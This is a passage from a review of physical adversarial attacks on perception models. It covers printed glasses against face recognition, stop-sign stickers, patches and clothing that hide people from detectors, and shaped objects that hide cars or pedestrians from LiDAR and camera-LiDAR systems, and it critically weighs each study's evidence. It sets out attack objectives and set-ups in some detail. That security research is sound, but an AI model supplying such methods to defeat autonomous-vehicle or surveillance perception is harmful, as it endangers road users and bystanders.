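| | C | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Against the smaller network, wearer C failed to avoid recognition with the standard frames and needed larger ones covering 10% of the picture. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network associated glasses with C because C was the only one of the three who wore them in the training photographs.

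The trial compared the printed frames with bare faces, not with plain frames of the same size, so it doesn't show how much the optimized pattern helped wearers avoid recognition. When the researchers tested a commercial face recognition service on image files, randomly coloured glasses were enough to avoid recognition in several pictures. Impersonation is better evidence for the optimized pattern, since ordinary glasses would rarely make a system mistake the wearer for a particular other person. But impersonation success rates ranged from 16% to 100% across six pairs of wearer and target, which is too few to predict the rate for another pair.

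### A turtle from every side

The glasses only had to work from the front. Athalye and colleagues wanted an object that a classifier would mislabel from any side, so they made the drawing of the object part of the optimization. For a given pose and lighting, every pixel in the picture of a 3D model is a weighted sum of pixels in its surface texture $x$, plus a constant. The program can therefore calculate how each spot on the surface affects the label. It looks for a new texture $x'$ that maximizes

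$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))-\lambda\,\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\|_2\big]$$

Here $t$ renders the object in a random pose, $y_t$ is the target label, and LAB is a colour space in which distances roughly match perceived differences. The second term keeps the object looking similar to the original.

In simulation, they gave each of ten objects 20 random target labels. Inception v3 returned the target label in 83.4% of views on average, but the rate varied widely between objects and targets. They then had two objects printed in full colour and took 100 photographs of each, walking around them and moving them up and down.

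| Object and target | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle as rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball as espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognized unaltered prints of the same objects in every photograph, so neither the printing nor the camera explains the errors. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as revolver or holster for the turtle and coffee for the baseball.

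The two objects show that a physical attack can work from many sides and in very different lighting. They are weaker evidence about distance, because the simulated camera's distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units during optimization. A hundred photographs of one turtle give a good estimate of how often the attack succeeds with that turtle, but not of how often it would succeed with a newly printed object.

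### Stickers on stop signs

Road signs bring distance back in, because a car approaches them. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed posters and stickers that would make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. Their method solves

$$\min_\delta\;\lambda\|M_x\cdot\delta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

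The mask $M_x$ is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. $T_i$ rotates and resizes the pattern to fit the sign in picture $x_i$, and $J$ is low when the model $f$ gives the target label $y^*$. $X^V$ includes both real photographs of signs at different distances and angles and synthetic variations, because the researchers feared that synthetic variations alone would miss some physical effects. To decide where to put stickers, they first optimized a pattern over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours few changes, and noted where the changes were concentrated.

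They photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away. For the drive-by test, they fixed a smartphone to a car, started about 250 feet away on a straight road and drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, using every tenth frame of the video. They attacked two small classifiers they had trained, one on mostly American signs (LISA-CNN) and one on mostly German ones (GTSRB-CNN). The table shows the share of pictures classified as the target label.

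| Attack | Classifier | Fixed positions | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not tested |
| Black and white blocks | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white blocks | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

LISA-CNN classified every unaltered sign correctly. A sticker also made Inception v3 label a microwave as a phone from nine of ten positions, so the method isn't limited to signs or small classifiers.

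The 15 positions cover distances and angles unevenly. Angles of 45 and 60 degrees occur only at 5 feet, and every picture beyond 20 feet is taken straight on. All five failures of the graffiti stickers were within 10 feet. A perfect score over 15 independent trials would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 82%, and pictures of one sign are not independent.

### Would a moving camera break the attack?

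Lu, Sibai and colleagues challenged the first stop-sign results the same year in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017). They filmed altered stop signs outdoors and found that the pattern hardly affected a detector. They suspected that the changing distance and angle disrupted the pattern.

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt's group's own photographs and videos of its altered stop signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

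Their explanation was that Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each picture to the sign before classifying it. A sign that is 100 pixels wide in one frame and 40 in another fills the same 32 by 32 square after cropping and resizing, which removes most of the effect of distance and much of the effect of angle. A detector has to locate the sign itself, and the box it draws is imprecise and includes some of the surroundings. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack on a detector, not that detectors were immune.

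Eykholt and colleagues confirmed that they had cropped the images by hand to match the pictures used in the optimization, so the criticism of the cropping was fair. When they cropped more or less at random, keeping most of the sign, the black and white stickers produced the target label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. They still caused some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. Imprecise cropping therefore weakens a targeted attack but doesn't prevent misclassification.

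The test with YOLO and Faster R-CNN is weaker evidence because Eykholt's group had not designed the signs for those detectors. It tested whether the attack transferred, and patches often transfer poorly. By December 2017, Lu's own group had made patterns that fooled detectors, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) presents them as the first of their kind.

Eykholt's group then adapted its method to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). Outdoors, a poster fooled YOLO in 72.5% of video frames and stickers did so in 63.5%. The same poster, which was not designed for Faster R-CNN, fooled that detector in 85.9% of frames in the laboratory but only 40.2% outdoors. These results refute the strong version of the objection, that a changing view protects detectors, but support a weaker one, since success on Faster R-CNN fell by more than half outside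 the laboratory.

The effect of such rates on a car depends on how it combines detections across frames. If it takes a majority vote, a 72.5% failure rate will usually hide the sign. If a single detection is enough, the attack has to succeed in every frame. If failures were independent across frames, the chance of ten in a row would be $0.725^{10}$, or about 4%. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so failures come in runs and the true figure is probably higher. Settling this requires tests of whole cars.

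### Patches for hiding people

People are harder to cover with a pattern than signs are, because they differ in shape, pose and clothing. In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé trained a patch on photographs of people to lower YOLOv2's objectness score, the model's estimate of how likely a box is to contain any object. They included both of Sharif's penalties, printed the patch on cardboard and held it in front of the body.

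The evidence that the patch by Thys and colleagues works is much stronger for image files than in person. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) retested it on a standard set of photographs of people, counting YOLOv2's detections without a patch as 100%. Average precision was 25.0% with the patch and 92.2% with a patch of random pixels, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect. In person, Thys and colleagues gave a demonstration but no measured success rate.

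Patterns printed on cloth also fold and stretch. For a printed T-shirt, Kaidi Xu and colleagues (2020) modeled these changes with a thin-plate spline, a formula that smoothly bends a flat picture so that chosen points move as they would on fabric. Including these bends in EOT produced a pattern that hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 74% of cases digitally and 57% physically, compared with 18% for an earlier physical attack. These results are unusual in allowing a direct comparison between digital and physical success rates, and the physical rate was lower by about a quarter. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2020) also tested patterns on clothing, along with printed posters.

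### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Bagley and colleagues tried to make patches that survive distance. Their program groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into clusters and paints each cluster in its average colour. A pixel joins the cluster for which

$$D=\sqrt{\omega D_s^2+D_c^2}$$

is smallest, where $D_s$ is the distance in position, $D_c$ the difference in colour and $\omega$ the weight given to position. The program repeats the grouping throughout the optimization. If one pixel in a cluster of 20 changes, all 20 move by a twentieth of that amount, so only changes that help the whole cluster have much effect. The result is a pattern of coarse patches of colour that shrinks with less loss than fine speckle.

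On image files, two of these patches lowered YOLOv2's average precision to 16.3% and 22.2%, compared with 25.0% for the 2019 patch. The difference may be partly due to chance. When Bagley and colleagues retrained the 2019 design without the printability penalty, average precision was 44.6%. Removing a restriction should not weaken an attack, so results probably vary a lot between training runs. The researchers also trained patches with many different settings before comparing two of them with the older patch.

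The physical trial showed patches on a screen instead of printing them. The screen was held against six life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities in a laboratory with controlled light, and the camera stood 2 to 9 metres away, at up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down. This is a fairer comparison of patches than most, because a screen can show each patch in exactly the same place and a cut-out never changes its pose. However, it doesn't test how printing or the movement of cloth affects the patches.

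The clustered patches lowered the detector's scores more than the 2019 patch at most distances and angles. All the patches generally weakened with distance, though with large, irregular jumps. Even without a patch, the cut-outs were harder to detect from far away, and that effect shouldn't be attributed to an attack. In a smaller test on real people, both kinds of patch usually failed when the wearer turned or moved the patch out of place.

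The patches were even less effective against detectors they weren't made for. On image files, the clustered patches made for YOLOv2 left the largest version of YOLOv5 at about 78% average precision and Faster R-CNN at about 70%. Bagley and colleagues also ran a physical version of this test, but considered the results too poor to report. Leaving out such failures makes the whole field harder to judge, because published success rates then look better than typical ones.

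Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, attack three stages of a detector at once. Their patch lowers the detector's confidence, shifts its boxes away from the person and interferes with the step that removes overlapping boxes. On image files, average precision for eight detectors fell to between 0.9% and 28.4%. The paper assumes an attacker without access to the model, but these figures come from patches trained on the detector they attacked. When patches trained on one detector were used against another, average precision on the same images was between 0.1% and 44.3%.

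In the physical experiment, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 cm square. Yan and colleagues tested three distances (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres) and three angles (straight on and 30 degrees to either side), with 20 trials at each combination. They report that the patch worked best straight on at 1 to 1.5 metres.

The paper calls 1.5 metres far range for surveillance, but a camera on a ceiling or across a street would usually be much farther away. The cut-out trial covered distances from 2 to 9 metres, and at 9 metres the same patch would look a sixth as wide as at 1.5. There were also few trials. Even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of about 86%, if the trials were independent. Repeated pictures of the same people are not independent, and the paper doesn't give the number of volunteers or identify the camera. These trials can't show how well the patch would work on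 people of other builds, in other clothes or through another lens.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting the weight of each detector during training. On image files from COCO, the patch lowered the mAP of a third detector, SSD, to 32.1%, compared with 52.1% for a plain white patch. The white patch covers the same area, so the difference is good evidence of some transfer.

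The physical evidence is much more limited. Zhu and colleagues photographed printed pictures that contained the patch, then put printed patches on vehicles outdoors and on people indoors. They show detections with and without the patch in several of these scenes and describe the success rates as consistently high. They don't report the rates, distances or number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether the pictures are typical or the best of many.

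## Objects placed in front of laser scanners

A printed pattern that hides a person from a camera has little effect on a LiDAR. The scanner emits a laser pulse, measures the time $t$ until the reflection returns and calculates the distance as $ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. The reflection from a board 15 metres away returns after about 100 nanoseconds, whatever the board's colour.

Ink can change how much of the laser pulse comes back, which many scanners record as intensity. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, considered it unclear how to adapt attacks designed for natural light to the scanners' infrared light. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OBJVANISH*, altered the intensity for simulated pedestrians, and in one scene the share that the detector PointRCNN found fell from 90% to 74%. Giving the pedestrians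 objects to carry had a much larger effect, lowering the share to 38%.

Shape and position matter more because they determine where the points fall and what the object hides. A mirror, by contrast, reflects most of the pulse in another direction. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) treats mirrors as a means of attack, and *MirrorGuard* (2026) proposes a defence against them.

### Choosing positions

In *Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) carried out the first physical attack on LiDAR segmentation. They aimed to make a model label a parked vehicle as ground, or the road ahead as vegetation. A car that fails to detect the parked vehicle might hit it, and one that mistakes the road for vegetation might stop or swerve.

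Their program searches for positions, not shapes. It represents each object as a random cluster of at most ten points, no more than 30 cm across, and draws new clusters at every step. Positions that work with many random clusters should also work with real objects of about that size. The attacker first drives through the place with a similar scanner, approaching from the directions the victim might take. The program then looks for one set of positions that works on all the recorded scans, measured from something fixed such as the back of the parked car. It minimizes

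$$L^*=L_t+\eta L'_t,\qquad L_t=L_{\mathrm{seg}}+\alpha L_{\mathrm{sem}}+\beta L_{\mathrm{occ}}$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$ are fixed weights. $L_{\mathrm{seg}}$ stays high until the target points take the label the attacker wants. $L_{\mathrm{sem}}$ compares the model's overall features for the scene with those for reference scans, such as a road with no cars. $L_{\mathrm{occ}}$ heavily penalizes positions where something blocks the scanner's view of the object. $L'_t$ is the gradient of $L_t$. Keeping it small favours positions where a slight shift makes little difference, because nobody can place an object exactly.

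The white-box version uses the model's gradients. The black-box version maintains a population of 180 candidate sets of positions, mixes them and keeps the better ones.

Zhu and colleagues first tested the black-box version on recorded street scans from SemanticKITTI. They used 20 scenes for each goal, with five consecutive scans per scene and five added clusters. They define the success rate as the percentage of target points that take the label the attacker wants.

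| Model | Vehicle labelled as ground | Road labelled as vegetation |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 82 | 78 |
| SqueezeSeg | 77 | 66 |
| Cylinder3D | 72 | 63 |
| PointNet++ | 69 | 60 |
| PointASNL | 62 | 58 |

The white-box version did only slightly better. Clusters at random positions had little effect, so the search accounts for most of the damage. PointNet's weakness is consistent with its design: it takes a maximum over a whole block of the scene, so a few extra points can influence every label in the block.

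The attack gets harder as the victim keeps moving. When the positions had to work for 30 consecutive scans instead of five, the attack on PointNet relabelled 55% of vehicle points and 36% of road points. Shifting each cluster by up to 30 cm lowered the five-scan figures to 61% for vehicle points and 50% for road points.

### Cardboard in a parking lot

For the physical trials, Zhu and colleagues mounted an Ouster OS1-64 scanner on the roof of a car and put three pieces of cardboard, each at most 30 cm across, on poster stands. They attacked only PointNet, as a black box. In each trial below, they drove towards the same parked car, from 20 metres away to 5 metres away.

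| Trial | Scans | Vehicle points labelled as ground |
|---|---|---|
| Straight approach | 70 | 97.7% |
| Approaches from several directions | 210 | 96.0% |
| Cardboard shifted by up to 30 cm | 69 | 96.0% |
| Two traffic signs and a billboard instead of cardboard | 65 | 95.8% |
| Another car driving past | 76 | 72.3% |

The paper's headline figure of over 90% therefore applies to hiding one parked car, without passing traffic, from the most vulnerable of the five models. For the road surface, the success rate was 71 or 72% at every speed from 5 to 25 miles per hour, slightly below the 78% in tests on files. But hiding the car worked better outdoors than on files, perhaps because a quiet parking lot is a simpler scene than a street. The researchers did not drive past randomly placed cardboard for comparison.

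The percentages also count points, not scans. On the straight approach, the model relabelled every point on the car in 44 of 47 scans from beyond 10 metres, but in 12 of 23 from closer. (These counts add up to 56 fully hidden scans, but the paper gives a total of 54.) In the remaining scans, five to ten points kept the vehicle label, which may be enough to reveal the car. According to Cao, Xiao and colleagues, version 2.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, can form an obstacle from as few as four points if its model is confident enough about them.

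### Shaping an object with a simulated scanner

An attacker who wants to optimize a shape has to know how each change would alter the scan, and can't print a new object thousands of times. A differentiable LiDAR renderer calculates this instead. Suppose a pulse travels from the scanner in direction $\mathbf r$ and hits a flat triangle of the object's surface. If $\mathbf v$ is a corner of the triangle and $\mathbf n$ is perpendicular to it, the pulse travels a distance of

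$$d=\frac{\mathbf n\cdot \mathbf v}{\mathbf n\cdot \mathbf r}$$

Moving a corner changes $d$ smoothly, so the program can work backwards from the detector's confidence to find the best direction to move each corner. The renderer also deletes the background points that the object would block. Every simulated point therefore lies on the path of a possible laser pulse, which isn't true of most attacks on stored point clouds.

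LiDAR-Adv, by Cao, Xiao and colleagues, uses such a renderer against Apollo. Apollo sorts the points into cells and counts them, and a count has no useful gradient because a point is either in a cell or not. LiDAR-Adv therefore spreads each point over the eight nearest cells. If the cells have sides of 1, a point at (0.8, 0.7, 0.1) adds 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.5, to the cell centred on (1, 1, 0). Apollo would count the point as 1 in that cell, so LiDAR-Adv then applies a sharper formula that brings the share close to 1 while keeping a gradient.

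Starting from a cube with 50 cm sides, LiDAR-Adv produced an undetected object for 32 of 45 combinations of position and angle, and an evolutionary search without gradients succeeded for 28. With 75 cm cubes the figures fell to 23 and 16, because a larger object reflects more pulses. Apollo missed a full-size print in all 36 scans from a passing car, but it also missed an ordinary box in 6 of 18, which weakens the comparison. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which shares authors with LiDAR-Adv, had a better control. Apollo's LiDAR model detected the printed 75 cm object in 1 of 108 scans and a box of the same size in 84 of 99.

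### Hiding a car or a person

*Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) hides a car by putting an object on its roof, whereas LiDAR-Adv hides the object itself. Tu and colleagues optimized one shape, up to 1.4 metres across and 1 metre high, to work on every car in the KITTI street scans. It hid 77% of cars from PIXOR (a detector that divides space into cells), 57.5% from PointPillars and 32.3% from PointRCNN. These results are simulated, as Tu and colleagues never printed the object.

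A car counted as hidden unless the intersection over union between a detected box and its true box, seen from above, exceeded 0.7, so an attack could succeed by only shifting the detected box. An unaltered canoe carried as cargo hid 27% of cars from PIXOR, and an unaltered couch hid 23%. Moving points on the objects' surfaces by up to 3 cm raised these figures to 59.5% and 69%.

Retraining PIXOR with random shapes on car roofs reduced the attack's success from 77% to 14%, even though Tu and colleagues optimized a new object against the retrained model. Accuracy on ordinary scans did not fall. Much of the original weakness may have come from training data with too few cars carrying objects on their roofs.

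In one of Tu and colleagues' tests, a genetic search did about as well as a gradient method. In the 2021 study by Cao, Wang and colleagues, however, a genetic search succeeded in 9% of scenes and the gradient method in all of them. A renderer is useful with either method because the attacker can test each candidate shape without a real drive.

Li and colleagues hide pedestrians from a detector without using a 3D printer. Their program builds a text prompt from a verb, an object and a pose, such as a person holding an umbrella on the head. A text-to-3D model generates the figure, a renderer adds it to a scan, and the program changes the words to lower the detector's confidence. The program chooses from 13 everyday objects, including a guitar case, a folding chair and a wheelchair, so an attacker can copy the result with real ones.

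In simulation, this hid the pedestrian from PointRCNN in 94.6% of cases, but simpler methods came close. Averaged over six detectors, optimized prompts succeeded 88% of the time and random ones 71%. In a separate simulation, plain cubes in front of the torso hid 80% of pedestrians on average. Any change to a person's outline seems to produce most of the effect.

For the physical test, participants walked towards a stationary car with a 128-beam scanner. The attack's success rate ranged from 82 to 91% across the six detectors, and from 72 to 83% when people walked across the scanner's view instead. Only five people took part, in ten poses, with one carrying the objects. Li and colleagues don't report how often the detectors missed the same people without the objects.

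### What changes with the set-up

These success rates come from different scanners, detectors, targets and definitions of success. For example, Tu and colleagues reported a 32% success rate against PointRCNN when hiding cars in recorded scans. Li and colleagues' version of the method reached 79% against the same detector, but it was hiding simulated pedestrians.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, tried to make such attacks easier to compare. Earlier studies had used different starting shapes, positions and limits on the shape, and few had published their code. Many had also attacked only the first stage of detectors that propose boxes and then refine them. Cheng and colleagues released code for a standard test with a rooftop object that starts as a sphere. Their success rate is the relative fall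 in mAP, so it isn't comparable with Tu and colleagues' share of hidden cars. It also depends on the type of box used, as one object lowered PointPillars' mAP by 44% for 3D boxes but only 23% for boxes seen from above.

They also tested the unaltered sphere. They optimized every object on KITTI and then also tested it on simulated scans from CARLA. The table gives the relative fall in 3D mAP, in percent, for four of their five detectors.

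| Detector | KITTI: sphere | KITTI: Tu's method | KITTI: Cheng's method | CARLA: sphere | CARLA: Cheng's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15.3 | 22.4 | 35.2 | 48.3 | 56.3 |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5 | 7.0 | 32.0 | 41.2 | 38.7 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2 | 21.5 | 29.8 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| SECOND | 9.6 | 12.7 | 17.5 | 47.0 | 46.1 |

On KITTI, Cheng's method beat the sphere on all four detectors, while Tu's method did worse than the sphere on PV-RCNN. In CARLA, Cheng's method lost its advantage over the sphere on three of the four detectors. Its objects still reduced detection performance substantially, but mainly because they were large objects on the roof. The exception was PointPillars, whose mAP in simulated traffic where a car cuts in ahead was 0.61 with no object, 0.58 with the sphere and 0.33 with the optimized shape.

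Tests on real scanners are much less well documented than simulations. Cheng and colleagues printed one object, put it on a small car and showed that it misled a LiDAR detector. They report no success rate and no result for a printed sphere, so the demonstration can't support their conclusion that simulation is an effective proxy for physical tests. They also set intensity to zero throughout because its values vary between scanners, so their results don't show how an object's material would affect the attack.

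### Adding a camera

Cardboard placed beside a parked car does not block a camera's view of the car. Many driving systems combine cameras with laser scanners on the assumption that at least one of the two will give a correct reading.

Cao, Wang and colleagues tried to disprove that assumption with a single object whose shape affects both the LiDAR scan and the outline and shading in the camera image. They did not change the object's colour, because a strange pattern would look suspicious and be hard to print. Their program deformed a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car, moving each point of the surface by at most 2 cm along each axis. An attack counted as a success only if the camera model and the LiDAR model both missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered it.

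Across four pairs of models and 100 KITTI scenes, the attack succeeded in 91 to 100% of cases when the object was 7 metres ahead. Random dents of similar size in the cone succeeded in 8% of cases.

The researchers physically tested fooling both sensors at once only in miniature, because they had lost access to their test vehicle. They printed the adversarial cone at about a seventh of its size and placed it on a paper road in front of a small LiDAR and a phone camera. Both models missed it at 18 of 20 positions, while the system detected a normal cone at 19. The positions were all within a 6 cm square, equivalent to 40 cm on a real road, about 3 metres from the sensors. Scaling the scan up to full size also magnifies the scanner's measurement errors, so the miniature is only a rough substitute for a real street.

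An attacker doesn't always have to fool both sensors. Frustum-PointNet detects a car in the camera image and then searches for its LiDAR points in that direction. In a chain like this, a failure at either step loses the car, so the camera is no backup. In ten KITTI scenes, Zhu and colleagues made Frustum-PointNet miss 87% of vehicles by adding only clusters of LiDAR points. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) instead attacked only the camera input, using a patch. Across six fusion models and one camera-only model, mean average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353, though most of the tests were digital. *Towards Universal Physical Attacks On Cascaded Camera-Lidar 3D Object Detection Models* (2021) attacked both inputs of a chained detector and reduced its accuracy by nearly 73%.

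The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes an object that combines smooth metal to deflect radar, a colour patch to fool the camera and reflective properties that interfere with the LiDAR. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars and found that only a few covered attacks on combined sensors. It also criticizes the field for limited real-world testing and short trials.

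### Tracking over time

Driving systems combine information from several scans, as Apollo's tracker does with detections, so an attack that works only now and then may achieve nothing. A placed object has an advantage here over random sensor noise because it stays where it is. Its errors persist from scan to scan, as *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work, and a tracker can't simply average them away.

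The attack still has to work throughout the vehicle's approach. Cao, Wang and colleagues optimized their cone over random shifts and rotations, a form of EOT, and tested it in simulation at distances from 5 to 35 metres. Success rose from about 80% to about 96%. In Zhu and colleagues' test, success fell from 83% to 55% with longer sequences, which shows how much harder the task can become when one arrangement has to work on many scans.

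The physical trials counted errors in separate scans and did not measure how a tracker would respond. Zhu and colleagues' drives also began only 20 metres from the parked car, although their scanner has a range of about 120 metres. An approaching vehicle might detect the parked car from farther away and keep tracking it through the scans in which the cardboard hides it, for as long as its tracker's rules for dropping an object allow.

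## What people notice, and patches made to look natural

Cardboard beside a parked car or a garish square on a shirt can fool a model but still fail as an attack if someone removes it or takes over the steering. "Visible" can mean that people can see a pattern, that it looks out of place, or that they would act on it, and a pattern may meet only some of these conditions. Anyone can see a picture of a dog on a T-shirt, but few would find it strange. A large stain on a road may look strange and still not make a driver brake.

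### Three ways to disguise a pattern

The simplest way to make a patch look natural is to start from an ordinary picture and change each pixel value only within a small limit, as Brown and colleagues did with their tie-dye peace signs.

Another method searches among the outputs of an image generator, a network that turns a short list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic picture. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, mostly used BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, and set it to draw dogs. Their program never edits the patch directly. It looks for a latent vector $z$ whose picture $G(z)$ hides people from a detector:

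$$\min_z\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\big[D^{\,j}_{\mathrm{obj}}(I'_i)\,D^{\,j}_{\mathrm{cls}}(I'_i)\big]+0.1\,TV(G(z))\quad\text{subject to}\quad |z_k|\le\tau$$

$I'_i$ is a photograph with the patch pasted onto people's clothes. For each box $j$, $D_{\mathrm{obj}}$ is the detector's probability that the box contains an object, and $D_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is its probability that the object is a person. Only the box with the highest product counts, so the program always works on the most confident detection. If one box scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and another 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, the program uses 0.72. $TV$ is total variation, the same penalty on abrupt changes that Sharif and colleagues used for their glasses.

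The limit $\tau$ applies to every number in the latent vector. The generator was trained on vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution, so vectors far from zero tend to give unrealistic pictures. Hu and colleagues usually set $\tau$ to 50, which is very loose, since only about one in 370 draws from this distribution falls outside the range $-3$ to $3$. Most of the realism therefore probably comes from the generator itself. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes a related attack, TnT, whose generator was trained on pictures of flowers and produces flower-like patches.

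Newer attacks guide a diffusion model. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, a method for making pictures that people take for logos or graffiti but a car's software recognizes as traffic signs. DiffSign generates a picture from a text prompt and crops it to its main object to keep the optimization focused there rather than on the background. It masks parts of the prompt and adds a loss based on CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to keep giveaways such as the word "STOP" out of the picture. The attacker can set the style with a reference picture or a written description.

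### What the disguise costs

Restricting the search can't improve the best possible result on the model under attack, because the unrestricted search includes every picture that the restricted one does. The restriction on generated patches is severe, since BigGAN's dogs depend on 120 numbers, while an attacker who edits a patch of 128 by 128 pixels directly can adjust 49,152 values. Hu and colleagues add that detectors learn from large collections of photographs to ignore the distortions that normally occur in them, so a more natural patch is closer to what the detector already ignores.

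They compared their dog patches with the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues on photographs of people. The table gives average precision in percent, counting each detector's results without a patch as 100.

| Detector | Random patch | Plain grey patch | Dog patch made for this detector | 2019 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 75.0 | 72.7 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 34.9 | 22.5 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 78.9 | 67.5 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
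| YOLOv4 | 76.7 | 66.5 | 22.6 | 12.9 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 75.7 | 64.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 73.0 | 61.5 | 42.5 | 39.4 |

The 2019 patch lowered average precision more than the dog patches did on all six detectors, even though Thys and colleagues had made it for only one. With the 2019 patch, YOLOv2's average precision was 2.1% in this test but 25.0% in the one by Bagley and colleagues, so these figures are comparable only within one test. The dog patches still worked much better than random or plain patches on the detectors they were made for. On Faster R-CNN, however, the dog patches made for other detectors left average precision between 52.5% and 61.8%, and several were hardly more effective than a plain grey patch.

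Different groups trained the two kinds of patch, so the patches differ in more than appearance. Hu and colleagues therefore also made five patches with latent vectors of different sizes and asked ten people to rank them from most to least natural. Patches that looked less natural were generally more effective. Five patches is a small sample, but the result agrees with the peace signs, which had to be much larger than undisguised patches to be equally effective.

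A generated patch is also less able to adapt to changing conditions. When Hu and colleagues combined rotation, shifts, creases, partial covering and blur, YOLOv4-tiny's average precision rose from 8.7% to 63.4%, weakening the attack. Training a patch on all of these changes, as EOT recommends, lowered it only to 60.4%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the generator may be unable to produce a picture that withstands all of the changes at once, and *DAP* (2023) makes the same criticism of generator-based attacks. The 8.7% was also a lucky result, since the supplement to Hu's paper gives an average of 15.0% over three starting points, which puts the other two patches at about 18%.

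With the patch on a real T-shirt and the wearer about two metres from the camera, YOLOv4-tiny detected the wearer 24 to 44% of the time, depending on the location. It always detected a companion in an ordinary shirt. In a further outdoor test, it detected the wearer 51% of the time from the front and 82% when the wearer turned.

Looking natural doesn't always make an attack less successful when the attacker doesn't have the target model. Chen Ma and colleagues report an average success rate of 83.3% for DiffSign in physical tests, about 4.9 times that of SIB, an older attack that adjusts pixels directly and produces conspicuous noise. They argue that pixel-level attacks fit the model they were built on too closely. Restricting the attack to plausible pictures may prevent some of that, although DiffSign differs from SIB in many other ways. The restriction also requires a diffusion model that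 can draw the object. In a test of this limit, success was 82.2% for stop signs but 14.6% for Chinese speed limit signs, which the model had not learned to draw.

*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge adversarial images made without a norm limit, also found no general trade-off between being hard to notice and transferring to other models. How hard an image was to notice had almost no correlation with how many of four additional models it fooled.

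### Asking people to rate pictures

The survey *From Vulnerability to Robustness* says that attackers can easily disguise patches as stickers, logos or graffiti. Evidence for such claims is often missing. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 papers on physical attacks. Twenty described their attack as natural or stealthy, but 11 of these included no experiment to support the claim, and only five had asked people about this.

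Li and colleagues then built the Physical Attack Naturalness dataset, which contains 2,688 pictures of cars from the CARLA driving simulator. Each car carried one of five published attacks, a harmless paint job or nothing unusual, and each version appeared in the same 384 combinations of background, light, angle and distance. The raters were 126 people recruited on a campus, with an average age of 22. Each rater looked at 320 pictures for 2.5 seconds each, while a device tracked their eyes, and then rated each picture's naturalness from 1 to 5. Each picture received an average of 15 ratings, and at least ten remained after quality checks.

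On a five-point scale, unaltered cars scored 3.93 on average, and the most natural-looking attack scored 2.77. That gap is large, given that some of these attacks were designed to look natural. Unaltered cars may have scored below 5 because the whole scene was computer graphics.

The main paper gives no measure of how closely the raters agreed. In interviews, two raters said they sometimes found two adjacent ratings equally suitable, and three said they had developed their own vague standard for each level.

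Changing the light, angle or distance could also raise an attack's naturalness rating by up to 35%. UPC, a camouflage pattern based on a picture of a bird, looked more natural overall than AdvCam, which was based on a cartoon character, but AdvCam looked more natural at 10 metres and from some angles. Researchers who show raters only one view of each attack could therefore find either one more natural.

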